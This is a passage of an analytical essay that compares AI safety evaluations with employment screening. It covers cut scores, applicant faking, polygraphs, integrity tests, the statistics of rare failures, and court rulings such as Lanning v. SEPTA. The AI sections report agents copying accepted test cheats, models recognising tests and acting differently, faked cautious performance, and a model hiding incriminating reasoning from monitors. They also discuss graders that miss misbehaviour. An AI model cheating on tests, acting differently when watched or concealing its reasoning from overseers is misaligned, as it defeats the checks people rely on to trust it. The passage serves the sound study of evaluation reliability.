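An evaluation can also be accurate about one situation but misleading about another. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that failed correct code, so they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, so it would have met a 10% limit. After agents saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, nearly all cheated.

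In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-4.1 cheated less than Terra when agents could see no accepted cheat, and much more when they could see one. With 78 agents in each group, the first difference could be due to chance, but the second almost certainly isn't. A developer that used the first column to choose between these models could easily have picked the wrong one for work in teams.

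Luna's 44% in the first column came mostly from one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment where agents had no earlier work to look at, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence and in 4 of 68 without it. Small details of a test can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, with 59 of 172 agents cheating after they had seen a cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem, in 70% of cases compared with 32%. Warnings from honest agents helped, especially when they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

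Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly, but they don't measure how often it does in real use.

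OpenAI's simulation would probably miss this kind of change, because it generates only one reply to an existing conversation. Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during evaluations. An employer would reach the same conclusion from a job analysis, since a test for a job done in teams should include some teamwork.

### How applicants prepare for tests

Job applicants know they are taking a test, and they can fake their answers most easily on personality questionnaires, where the desirable answer is often obvious. In 2006 the psychologist Scott Birkeland and colleagues pooled studies that compared applicants with people who had nothing at stake, and found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness. The differences were largest for the traits that employers value most, which suggests faking, although some applicants may really be more conscientious.

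Faking can do more damage at a cut score than a validity study would suggest. Suppose a test correlates 0.30 with performance, and one applicant in five inflates their score by a full standard deviation. If faking is unrelated to performance, the correlation falls only to 0.28. But if the employer takes the top 10%, about 55% of the people who pass will be fakers. The correlation changes little because it is calculated across all applicants, while the fakers are concentrated among the high scorers.

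However, in 2007 the psychologist Joyce Hogan and colleagues studied more than 5,000 applicants who took the same personality test again six months after an employer rejected them. The applicants had good reason to improve their answers, yet no more than about 5% raised their score on any scale by more than chance would explain. Perhaps most had presented themselves as well as they could the first time, or perhaps few people fake much outside the laboratory.

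Ability tests are harder to fake, but practice raises scores. John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies in 2007 and found that people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when they retook an ability test. The gain was larger if they had coaching or if the questions were identical. On a test that 30% of applicants pass, that gain would raise a group's pass rate to about 40%, even if nobody had become better at the job.

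But retesting sometimes rewards the right people. Hausknecht had earlier found that applicants for law enforcement jobs who needed more attempts to get in did better in training and were less likely to leave. Persistence may itself be useful in such a job. Employers usually allow retests but impose a waiting period and use different questions.

### Models that recognise a test

Many AI evaluations are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked a model whether sessions came from tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the sessions from each type of standard evaluation, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. On this measure, replaying real conversations is a clear improvement over standard evaluations. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of runs on alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real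 conversations.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model that suspects a user is checking whether it can follow a format from one that suspects a safety test. A developer could reduce the overall share of runs that mention a test without reducing the kind of awareness that affects safety. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that 24 of 37 open models could recognise tests better than chance. Some changes to how a request was framed raised compliance with harmful requests by up to 30 percentage points. But the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to act on it varied independently, so no single awareness score could predict how safe a model would be in use.

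Psychologists look for faking in patterns of answers, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this with AI models. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only in some parts of it. One check flags improbable patterns, such as passing hard items and failing easy ones. It caught more than 90% of the models that were cautious only in parts, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, because a consistently cautious model looks like a safer one. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% for both kinds. The first check wrongly flags one ordinary model in ten, and neither check has been tested on a model trained to avoid detection.

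The written reasoning that graders use to judge a model's intentions may also become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company found this mainly in tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often. If graders rely on the reasoning to identify deception, a fall in the measured rate of deception could mean that the model deceives less often or that less of its deception appears in its reasoning.

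### Training and testing until a version passes

A developer can coach a model for an evaluation much more thoroughly than an applicant can prepare for an exam, and the model may learn to behave well only in the test scenarios. Makers of hiring algorithms face a similar temptation to adjust a model until it meets the four-fifths rule.

The best protection is to keep some test material out of training. OpenAI did this in its static jailbreak tests, which use a fixed set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Half the prompts in each test came from an automated attacker that the company had not used to generate Astra's training data. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. That information helps outsiders judge how much a good score means, just as it helps an employer to know whether an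 applicant had already seen the test questions.

Choosing the version with the best score can distort a result even if the developer never trains on the test. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true cheating rate of 4%, and runs each one 500 times. The lowest score will typically be about 2.7%, by luck. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, users will see about 50% more cheating than reported. A fresh test of the chosen version would correct the estimate.

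Repeated attempts also make a pass easier to get. If an unsafe version passes a test 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is:

*1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83*

| Chance of passing one test | Two attempts | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

To keep the chance of a false pass over five independent attempts at 5%, the test can pass an unsafe version only about 1% of the time. Successive versions of a model are usually similar, so their results on the same test won't be fully independent and the total risk will be lower. Training against the test between attempts would raise the risk.

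A developer can reasonably retrain a model that fails a safety test, since the test is meant to find problems to fix. But it is hard to tell a real repair from a lucky pass, and the earlier failures are evidence about which one occurred. Suppose a safe model passes 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, and the two are equally likely before testing. After a pass on the first attempt, the chance that the model is unsafe is 25%. If retraining changes nothing that matters, that chance is 70% after one failure followed by a pass, and 94% after two failures followed by a pass.

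A regulator that sees only the final pass would estimate the risk at 25% in all three cases. Developers should therefore report every attempt and say what they changed after each failure.

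## Can a test show that a severe behaviour is rare enough?

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions may never appear in testing, even if the developer reports every attempt and never coaches the model. Employers faced this problem long ago, when they began screening for spies and thieves.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. US government agencies have used it to look for spies among their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the difficulty with 10,000 imaginary employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research supports. The agency can choose a strict threshold that catches most spies or a lenient one that spares most loyal employees:

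| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the strict threshold, only one flagged employee in 200 is a spy. The lenient threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody would be correct for 99.9%. Both results arise because only one employee in 1,000 is a spy. If half the employees were spies, 83% of those flagged at the strict threshold would be spies.

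Doctors seldom screen for very rare conditions unless they have a far more accurate test than the polygraph, or a better follow-up test for people who screen positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the National Research Council advised agencies to treat a failed test as, at most, a reason to investigate. It thought polygraphs might still deter some spies, because people believe they work, but warned that the same belief could lead agencies to relax their other security measures.

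The Energy Department later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing only employees in the most sensitive posts helps if the spies are among them. If all 10 spies were among 2,500 employees tested, the strict threshold would still catch eight and would wrongly flag about 400 people instead of 1,598.

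### What integrity tests predict

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use to screen for theft and other misconduct. Overt tests ask directly about attitudes to dishonesty, and personality-based tests look for traits such as unreliability. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, combined 665 correlations between test scores and later conduct or performance. They published the work the next year as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. The average correlation with misconduct was 0.47, but it depended heavily on how researchers measured the misconduct and whom they tested:

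| Evidence | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 |
| Misconduct from records and other outside sources | 0.32 |
| Applicants followed over time, outside sources, overt tests | 0.39 |
| Applicants followed over time, outside sources, personality-based tests | 0.29 |
| Applicants followed over time, outside sources, overt tests, theft only | 0.13 |

The last three rows come closest to a real hiring decision. The figure for theft may be too low because employers don't catch every thief, but Ones and colleagues calculated that correcting for even very unreliable theft records would raise it only to 0.20.

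Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants would steal, and the employer rejects the 2,000 with the worst scores. If scores and the tendency to steal follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.13, the rejected group would include 31 of the 100 thieves, compared with 20 if the employer rejected people at random. With a correlation of 0.39, it would include 58. An employer can reduce theft this way, but it also rejects many applicants who wouldn't have stolen, and it can't conclude that any particular person it hires won't steal.

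Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, reported lower figures from 104 studies that met their standards. The average correlation between test scores and misconduct was 0.32, but it was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and only 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records. The correlation with job performance was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in other studies.

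The publishers objected in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) that the new analysis contained coding errors, excluded relevant kinds of study, and implied that publishers produce biased research. *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, 2012) added that the analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that weren't integrity tests. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their inclusion criteria. Some of the excluded studies seemed to exaggerate validity, such as those that used polygraph results as the criterion and reported correlations as high as 0.80.

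Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two analyses' results for predictive studies of applicants that didn't rely on self-reports. They doubted that exclusions, statistical corrections or chance could explain the gap, but they couldn't find the cause because neither team had documented every correlation it used. The gap between publishers' results and other researchers' may also have an innocent explanation, but nobody can check it without the underlying results. AI developers test their own models, so they invite the same suspicion if they publish only a summary.

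### What zero failures prove

An employer can't give an applicant the same integrity test 10,000 times, but a developer can run a model that often. Suppose a model misbehaves at a true rate p and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n when n is large*

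The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the behaviour rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a model that misbehaves almost half the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 runs with no failures. A developer that wants to allow one failure needs 473 runs and has to choose that number in advance. If it plans 299 runs and adds 174 only when it sees a failure, a model with a 1% rate will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

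### Gates that require every repeat to pass

Some release rules rest on very few runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes that companies run each safety case three to five times and block the release of a business agent if any run fails. Song reasons that an agent that takes a prohibited action in one trial out of five would still cause a breach in use. That is a good reason to act on a failure, but five passes are not strong evidence of safety.

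The gate as a whole rests on more than five runs. In Song's constructed example, 20 cases test whether an agent escalates reviews that contain personal data, with five repeats each. Here is how often an agent would pass if every run had the same failure rate and the runs were independent:

| True failure rate | Passes one case (5 runs) | Passes all 20 cases (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% |
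| 1% | 95% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59% | Almost never |

If a severe behaviour never appears in 100 runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3%. If the five repeats of each case always gave the same result, the gate would have only 20 independent observations, and the bound would be 14%. The gate works well for its main purpose, which is to catch updates that break a rule the agent used to follow. But it can't show that leaks of personal data are rarer than one in 1,000, and Song's description of the safety thresholds as "absolute" could easily lead a manager to think it does.

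In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) had four small or older models answer each of 90 prompts three times and then 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record after 100 answers than after three. Some decline was inevitable because more answers give a model more chances to fail, but three clean answers to a prompt are weak evidence that the hundredth will be clean. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That finding applies to failure rates of several per cent, and a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would usually still be missed.

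### Telling a dangerous rate from a tolerable one

An upper bound doesn't take account of what an error would cost, so Kaur applies the error-cost rule to a clean test. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate. The likelihood ratio for n clean runs is:

*likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ*

If a false pass costs 100 times as much as a false fail and the prior odds are even, this ratio must be no more than 1/100:

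| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first row but far too few for the others.

A developer should hesitate before adopting these numbers as a release rule, because a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would have only a 1% chance of producing the 915 clean runs needed to pass. A larger test that allows some failures works better. With 5,000 runs, the same rule permits up to 29 failures, and a model at 0.5% would pass about 82% of the time.

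Few people would accept 29 failures if the behaviour were disabling a monitor. For severe behaviours, it makes more sense to set a much lower acceptable rate. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.01%, 463 clean runs satisfy the rule, and a model at the acceptable rate passes 95% of the time. It is still unclear what to do with a model whose rate is between the two, such as 0.3%.

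As a behaviour gets rarer, a clean result becomes weaker evidence compared with a failure. Kaur calculates the strength of each for 520 prompts, again comparing an unsafe rate with half that rate. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77, and one failure multiplies them by 1.54. If the rate is 0.001%, a clean result lowers the odds by less than 1%, while one failure nearly doubles them. But if the rate is 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure.

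All these figures assume independent trials. If the prompts come in families of 25 similar ones, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the test needs roughly 3,100 runs instead of 915.

The calculation also assumes a fixed scoring rule. In Broadwater's study, the small model Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time when only harmful answers counted as failures, and 19.5% when other failures to refuse counted too. A developer can make failures common enough to measure by counting milder ones, but a low rate of mild failures is only indirect evidence about severe ones.

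### Sharper tests need fewer trials

A developer can run fewer trials if the test separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of expert attackers gets an unsafe model to misbehave in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable model in 10%. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Three unsuccessful campaigns are 729 times as likely, which easily satisfies the rule. If the attackers instead succeed against acceptable models 85% of the time, it takes 12 unsuccessful campaigns to meet the same standard. A high success rate for attacks is therefore of little use unless the attacks mostly fail against safe models.

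The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because the attackers adapt each prompt to the last answer. To repeat the trial, the developer needs a different team or a fresh start. It also needs to measure the 90% figure by running the same kind of campaign on models that are known to misbehave. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. If the model under test recognises the campaign and behaves well, the real figure will be lower than the measured one.

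Very tempting scenarios can also help by reducing the number of runs needed. If a set of scenarios makes a behaviour 100 times as common in safe and unsafe models alike, a rate of 0.01% becomes 1%, and 915 clean runs provide as much evidence as 92,097 would without the increase. The developer then has to justify the factor of 100. If the scenarios raise the rate only 20 times, the same clean runs support a much weaker claim. Neither method directly measures how often the model misbehaves with ordinary users.

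### When the grader makes more errors than the model

So far the calculations have assumed that someone can recognise every failure. In practice, an AI grader usually reads the transcripts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of 100,000 runs, and the grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs:

| | Misbehaved | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
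| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only one flag in twelve is real. The agency with 10 spies had the same problem. A perfectly safe model would have a measured rate of 1.0%, so it could never meet a 0.1% limit on raw flags. It would get through 299 runs without a flag only 5% of the time.

A developer that knows the grader's error rates can correct the result:

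*true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

In this example, the corrected rate is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. The formula works well for common behaviours, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. If the grader's real false alarm rate were 1.1% and the developer still subtracted 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it were 0.9%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero.

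To estimate a 1% false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the developer would need to grade about 38,000 transcripts it knew to be harmless. Even that margin is as large as the rate of severe behaviour it wants to measure. If the developer knew both error rates exactly, chance would still leave a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 0.17% after 100,000 runs. The false alarm rate may also change with each new model, because a grader that is accurate on one model's writing can be less accurate on another's.

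It is better to have people check the flags. Reading 1,089 transcripts is manageable, and careful reviewers would find most of the 90 real cases. Their review is the accurate follow-up test that the polygraph lacked. But they would not see the 10 cases that the grader missed, which are among almost 99,000 unflagged runs. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would probably find none, so the developer has to measure the grader's detection rate on planted examples, though real misbehaviour may be harder to spot. If the grader catches only half of all cases, a result with no flags supports a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

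### Evidence from outside the test

Passive testing would not be sufficient for the worst behaviours even with a perfect grader. Suppose an agent does a million tasks a day, and the developer wants an expected rate of no more than one severe incident a year. The rate per task has to be below about one in 365 million, and showing this by the rule of three would take more than a billion runs without an incident. Kaur concludes that when a behaviour is too rare for any feasible test, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

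Safeguards outside the model are the most promising kind. Song wants separate software to authorise every action an agent proposes, so that an agent without permission to delete a file can't delete it, whatever it decides to do. Engineers can check a permission far more thoroughly than they can check a model's inclinations. A separate safeguard can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 3,000 clean runs show that a model attempts an action in fewer than 0.1% of tasks, and a monitor stops all of 3,000 staged attempts, which suggests that it misses fewer than 0.1%. Multiplying the two bounds suggests fewer than one completed action per million tasks. This takes 6,000 trials, whereas a direct test would take three million. Multiplying the bounds is valid only if the failures are independent.

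Other evidence can also be weak in ways that are hard to measure. Kaur has calculated how much a clean benchmark can prove, but has not done the same for studies of a model's internal workings or for expert panels. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other screening methods, but found no serious studies of how well the combinations worked. A developer that says a behaviour is too rare to test should have to show how often its other evidence has been right.

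The reply also doesn't justify small tests of more common behaviours. A developer can do 3,000 runs, so it has little reason to offer five clean runs as evidence about a behaviour that might occur once in 100 tasks.

A limited release can show that a behaviour is rarer than any laboratory test will show. If a developer lets an agent do 100,000 closely monitored tasks a day, a month without an incident puts the upper bound on the behaviour's rate at about one in a million tasks, provided the monitor misses nothing and later users give the agent similar work. This approach is reasonable if the first occurrence would only lose someone a file. If it could kill people, the developer needs to show before release that the model can't behave that way or that something else will stop it.

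## How courts have judged hiring thresholds

A developer that has to show a model is safe enough to release has the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. American courts have argued since 1971 about how much of that burden an employer should carry when a hiring test screens out one group more than another. Whether a court upholds a cut score can depend on how it answers that question.

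### Who has to prove what

Courts call adverse impact "disparate impact", and a case about it can have three steps:

| Step | Who has the burden | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The applicants | A particular hiring practice causes a disparate impact |
| Justification | The employer | The practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity |
| Alternative | The applicants | Another practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and the employer refuses to adopt it |

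Boston's police department justified its hair test, for example, but still had to face a jury over the alternative of follow-up urine tests.

The Supreme Court began this line of cases with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or passing scores on general intelligence tests for many of its jobs. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices ruled against the company because it hadn't shown that either requirement was related to doing the work. They called business necessity "the touchstone", but in the next sentence asked only whether a practice was "related to job performance". A test can be related to a job without being necessary for it, and lawyers still disagree about which standard the Court meant.

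In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill hired a psychologist shortly before trial to compare test scores with supervisors' ratings. Some correlations were statistically significant, but the Supreme Court found several faults in the study, including its focus on employees near the top of the promotion ladder. High scores among the best senior workers don't show what a beginner needs, a point the Third Circuit drew on in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999).

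The Court made it much easier for employers to justify their hiring practices in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). A practice only had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". The employer had only a burden of production, meaning it had to offer some evidence of a justification. The applicants had the burden of persuasion, so they lost if the judge found the two sides' evidence equally convincing.

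Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which gave the employer both burdens at the justification step. An employer now loses if the evidence for and against its test is evenly balanced. Congress said it was restoring the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but it didn't define the term. Judge Joseph Weis, dissenting in the 1999 Third Circuit case, wrote that Congress had "punted".

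### The federal standard for cut scores

Under Section 5(H) of the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), employers should normally set a reasonable cut score that fits "normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". An employer that ranks applicants on a properly validated test may use a higher cut score if applicants below it have little or no chance of being hired, but it should consider the adverse impact.

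An employer can apply the phrase "within the work force" by checking how many of its satisfactory employees would fail the test. If many would, the cut score is probably too high. Section 5(G) adds that evidence good enough for a pass-fail test may not be good enough for ranking, since ranking relies on much smaller differences between scores.

In the 1980 case *Guardians*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied section 5(H) to a New York City police exam. The city had ranked the roughly 37,000 people who took the exam, counted down from the top until it had as many candidates as it needed, and set the passing score there, at 94 out of 100. The court thought the exam itself might be valid enough to use, but ruled the ranking and the passing score unlawful.

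The main problem was setting the cutoff at 94. Nearly 11,000 people, or 29% of the total, had scored within two points of it. The court estimated that someone who scored 94 could have scored anywhere from 89 to 99 on an equivalent exam. Thousands of applicants therefore passed or failed mostly by luck.

The judges would have accepted a professional estimate of the ability the job required, or at least a natural gap in the distribution of scores, without a follow-up study of job performance. The estimate is the better justification because a gap reduces the number of people who fall on the wrong side by chance but doesn't show that those below it would do the job badly. The city could also have set the line by its number of vacancies if it had first shown that higher scorers made better officers.

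Other courts have looked for the same kind of reason. In *Association Against Discrimination in Employment v. City of Bridgeport*, a 1979 case about a firefighters' exam, the trial judge counted the choice of passing score among the exam's faults. On that exam, 9% of minority candidates had passed, compared with 27% of other candidates. In 1996 a federal judge in California upheld the passing score on a basic skills test for teachers because it reflected reasonable judgements about the minimum skills teachers need. Employers can therefore rely on expert judgement to set a passing score, as long as that judgement is about the job.

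### Twelve minutes to run a mile and a half

SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, wanted fitter police officers for its subway patrols. In 1991 it hired an exercise physiologist, Paul Davis, to design a test. He consulted 20 experienced officers, who thought it reasonable to expect a colleague to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected this standard because he believed anyone could meet it.

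He decided instead that the job required an aerobic capacity of 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. When he realised that this would have a "draconian" effect on women, he lowered the figure to 42.5. An applicant could demonstrate that capacity by running 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, and SEPTA rejected anyone who took longer.

In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of men and 6.7% of women passed, an impact ratio of 0.12. *Third Circuit's Lanning v. SEPTA Decision* (Sharf, 1999) gives pass rates of 59% for men and 12% for women, a gap of 5.56 standard deviations. SEPTA conceded the disparate impact, so the dispute was about whether it could justify the 12-minute cutoff.

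At the 1998 trial, SEPTA's experts showed that fitter officers made more arrests and received more commendations. One testified that arrests rose linearly with fitness, so a higher cutoff would always produce more arrests and SEPTA could justify any cutoff. The trial judge ruled for SEPTA.

The Third Circuit reversed that decision in 1999 by two votes to one. It held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". A study showing that "more is better" may support a running test, but it would support a limit of 10 or 11 minutes just as well as one of 12. Using that argument, any employer whose work involved some strength or stamina could set a cutoff that excluded almost every woman.

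The court allowed a narrow exception for tests that cover nearly the whole job, such as a typing test for typists. In those cases, an employer might be able to hire applicants in order of their scores. Running was a much smaller part of police work. The most strenuous task SEPTA cited was running to help a colleague in trouble, which an officer did about twice a year on average.

SEPTA's own records also raised doubts about the limit. It had promoted and commended officers who failed its fitness test. In 1991, because of a clerical error, it hired a woman who had failed the run. She became a decorated officer and one of its two instructors in defensive tactics. Officers with an aerobic capacity below 37 had made an average of 13.6 arrests, against 13.9 for those at 48 or above. The trial judge had dismissed the evidence about serving officers as irrelevant, and the court told him to consider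 it.

The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* objects that the ruling stops employers from using tests to find the best candidates instead of adequate ones. It contrasts the ruling with *Allen v. Entergy*, in which the Eighth Circuit gave an employer more latitude over a skills test. The objection is strongest for jobs where better performance is always valuable. But the rule applies only to cutoffs with a disparate impact, and employers can seek better performance in other ways. The Third Circuit suggested combining a lower, validated cutoff with rewards for officers who became fitter.

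### The evidence that saved the cutoff

SEPTA returned to the trial court with studies that compared people who passed the run with people who failed it. The Third Circuit's *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002) reports these results:

| Measure of success | Passed the run | Failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 12 job standards | 70–90% | 5–20% |
| Met minimum job standards | 80% | 33% |
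| Could carry out an emergency assist | 84% | 14% |

The women who had sued argued that a cutoff is not a minimum if some people below it can do the job. The court replied that, by this reasoning, a test would be too strict even if people who failed it had only a 1% chance of success. It accepted the trial judge's reading of "minimum qualifications" as "likely to be able to do the job" and upheld the 12-minute limit, again by two votes to one.

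The court was right to reject the women's definition, since no imperfect test could meet it. But a comparison of everyone who passes with everyone who fails can't show where the line should be. Suppose 500 people take the run, 100 in each of these bands (the numbers are invented):

| Time for 1.5 miles | Can do the job |
|---|---|
| Under 11 minutes | 95% |
| 11–12 minutes | 85% |
| 12–13 minutes | 60% |
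| 13–14 minutes | 25% |
| Over 14 minutes | 5% |

With a 12-minute limit, 90% of those who pass can do the job, compared with 30% of those who fail. With a 13-minute limit, the figures are 80% and 15%. Either pair of figures would have looked convincing in court, but the 12-minute limit rejects 60 capable people whose times are just above it. By the court's definition, people with times in that range are likely to be able to do the job.

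SEPTA needed success rates for applicants who had just missed the 12-minute limit. The court said the studies showed a marked drop in projected success beyond that point. This is the right kind of evidence, but the figures the court quotes are averages for everyone who failed.

Theodore McKee, the dissenting judge, asked what chance of success between 20% and 100% an employer could insist on, and why. He also thought SEPTA's conduct contradicted its claim that the limit was necessary. Officers could start work up to two and a half years after the run without taking it again. An arbitrator had stopped SEPTA from disciplining serving officers who failed the run, but SEPTA had also promoted ten of them.

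McKee was particularly scathing about a study of how fast a transit officer might need to run to catch a suspect. Davis recruited 31 people at the University of Maryland's running track, while the university team was there, to stand in for suspects. Nine were on the team and ten were high school track stars. After the women's lawyers complained, the researchers removed the nine team members, but 14 of the remaining 22 were still trained athletes. McKee thought this sort of thing happens when researchers set out to defend a number that an employer has already chosen.

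The majority also pointed out that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass it. This weakens the claim that the test shut women out, but it doesn't show that 12 minutes was the minimum standard the job required, because applicants can also train to meet an unnecessary requirement.

### A lighter burden for dangerous jobs

Judge Weis, who dissented in the 1999 case, would have required less of SEPTA because public safety was at stake. He relied on the Tenth Circuit's *Spurlock v. United Airlines Inc* (1972). Paul Spurlock, a Black pilot with 204 hours of flying time, applied to be a flight officer, but United required 500 hours and a college degree. Only nine of its roughly 5,900 flight officers were Black. The court said that an employer's burden is lighter when the job demands more skill and a bad hire puts more people at risk. United's aircraft cost up to $20 million and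 carried as many as 300 passengers.

United supported the 500-hour requirement with the records of about 1,300 trainees:

| Flight hours before training | Trainees | Failed training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or fewer | 352 | 9.1% |
| 201–500 | 128 | 14.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 154 | 7.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 175 | 5.1% |
| More than 1,500 | 494 | 2.0% |

Of the trainees with 500 hours or fewer, 10.6% failed, compared with 3.8% of the rest, so experience clearly mattered. The evidence for setting the threshold at 500 hours is much weaker, because trainees just above it failed only slightly less often than those with 200 hours or fewer, a difference that chance could easily explain. A threshold of 1,500 hours would have separated the groups more sharply. About 85% of trainees in Spurlock's range of hours completed the course, so he would have met the "likely to be able to do the job" standard that the Third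 Circuit adopted 30 years later.

That standard may be too low for an airline, since an employer can reasonably want more than an 85% chance of success when training is expensive and mistakes can be fatal. United may also have hired inexperienced pilots only if they had other strengths, in which case the table understates the value of flying time. The company had even less support for the degree requirement, but the court accepted its officials' testimony that graduates cope better with classroom training.

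The Third Circuit refused to follow *Spurlock* in 1999, mainly because the Supreme Court had never adopted it. The court reasoned that safety belongs in the definition of the job, because an officer who endangers the public isn't performing successfully. This is the better approach in most cases, because the harm a bad hire could do is a good reason for a stricter cutoff, but not for accepting weaker evidence about where to set it.

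The best argument for *Spurlock* is that some evidence is too dangerous to collect. An airline can't put unqualified pilots in charge of passenger flights to find out how often they crash. Weis made a similar point when he rejected the complaint that SEPTA couldn't name a single criminal who had escaped because an officer was unfit. An employer shouldn't have to wait for an accident before it takes precautions. But it can still use simulators and training records, and both United and SEPTA had such evidence.

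### One bad stage, and an exam thrown out afterwards

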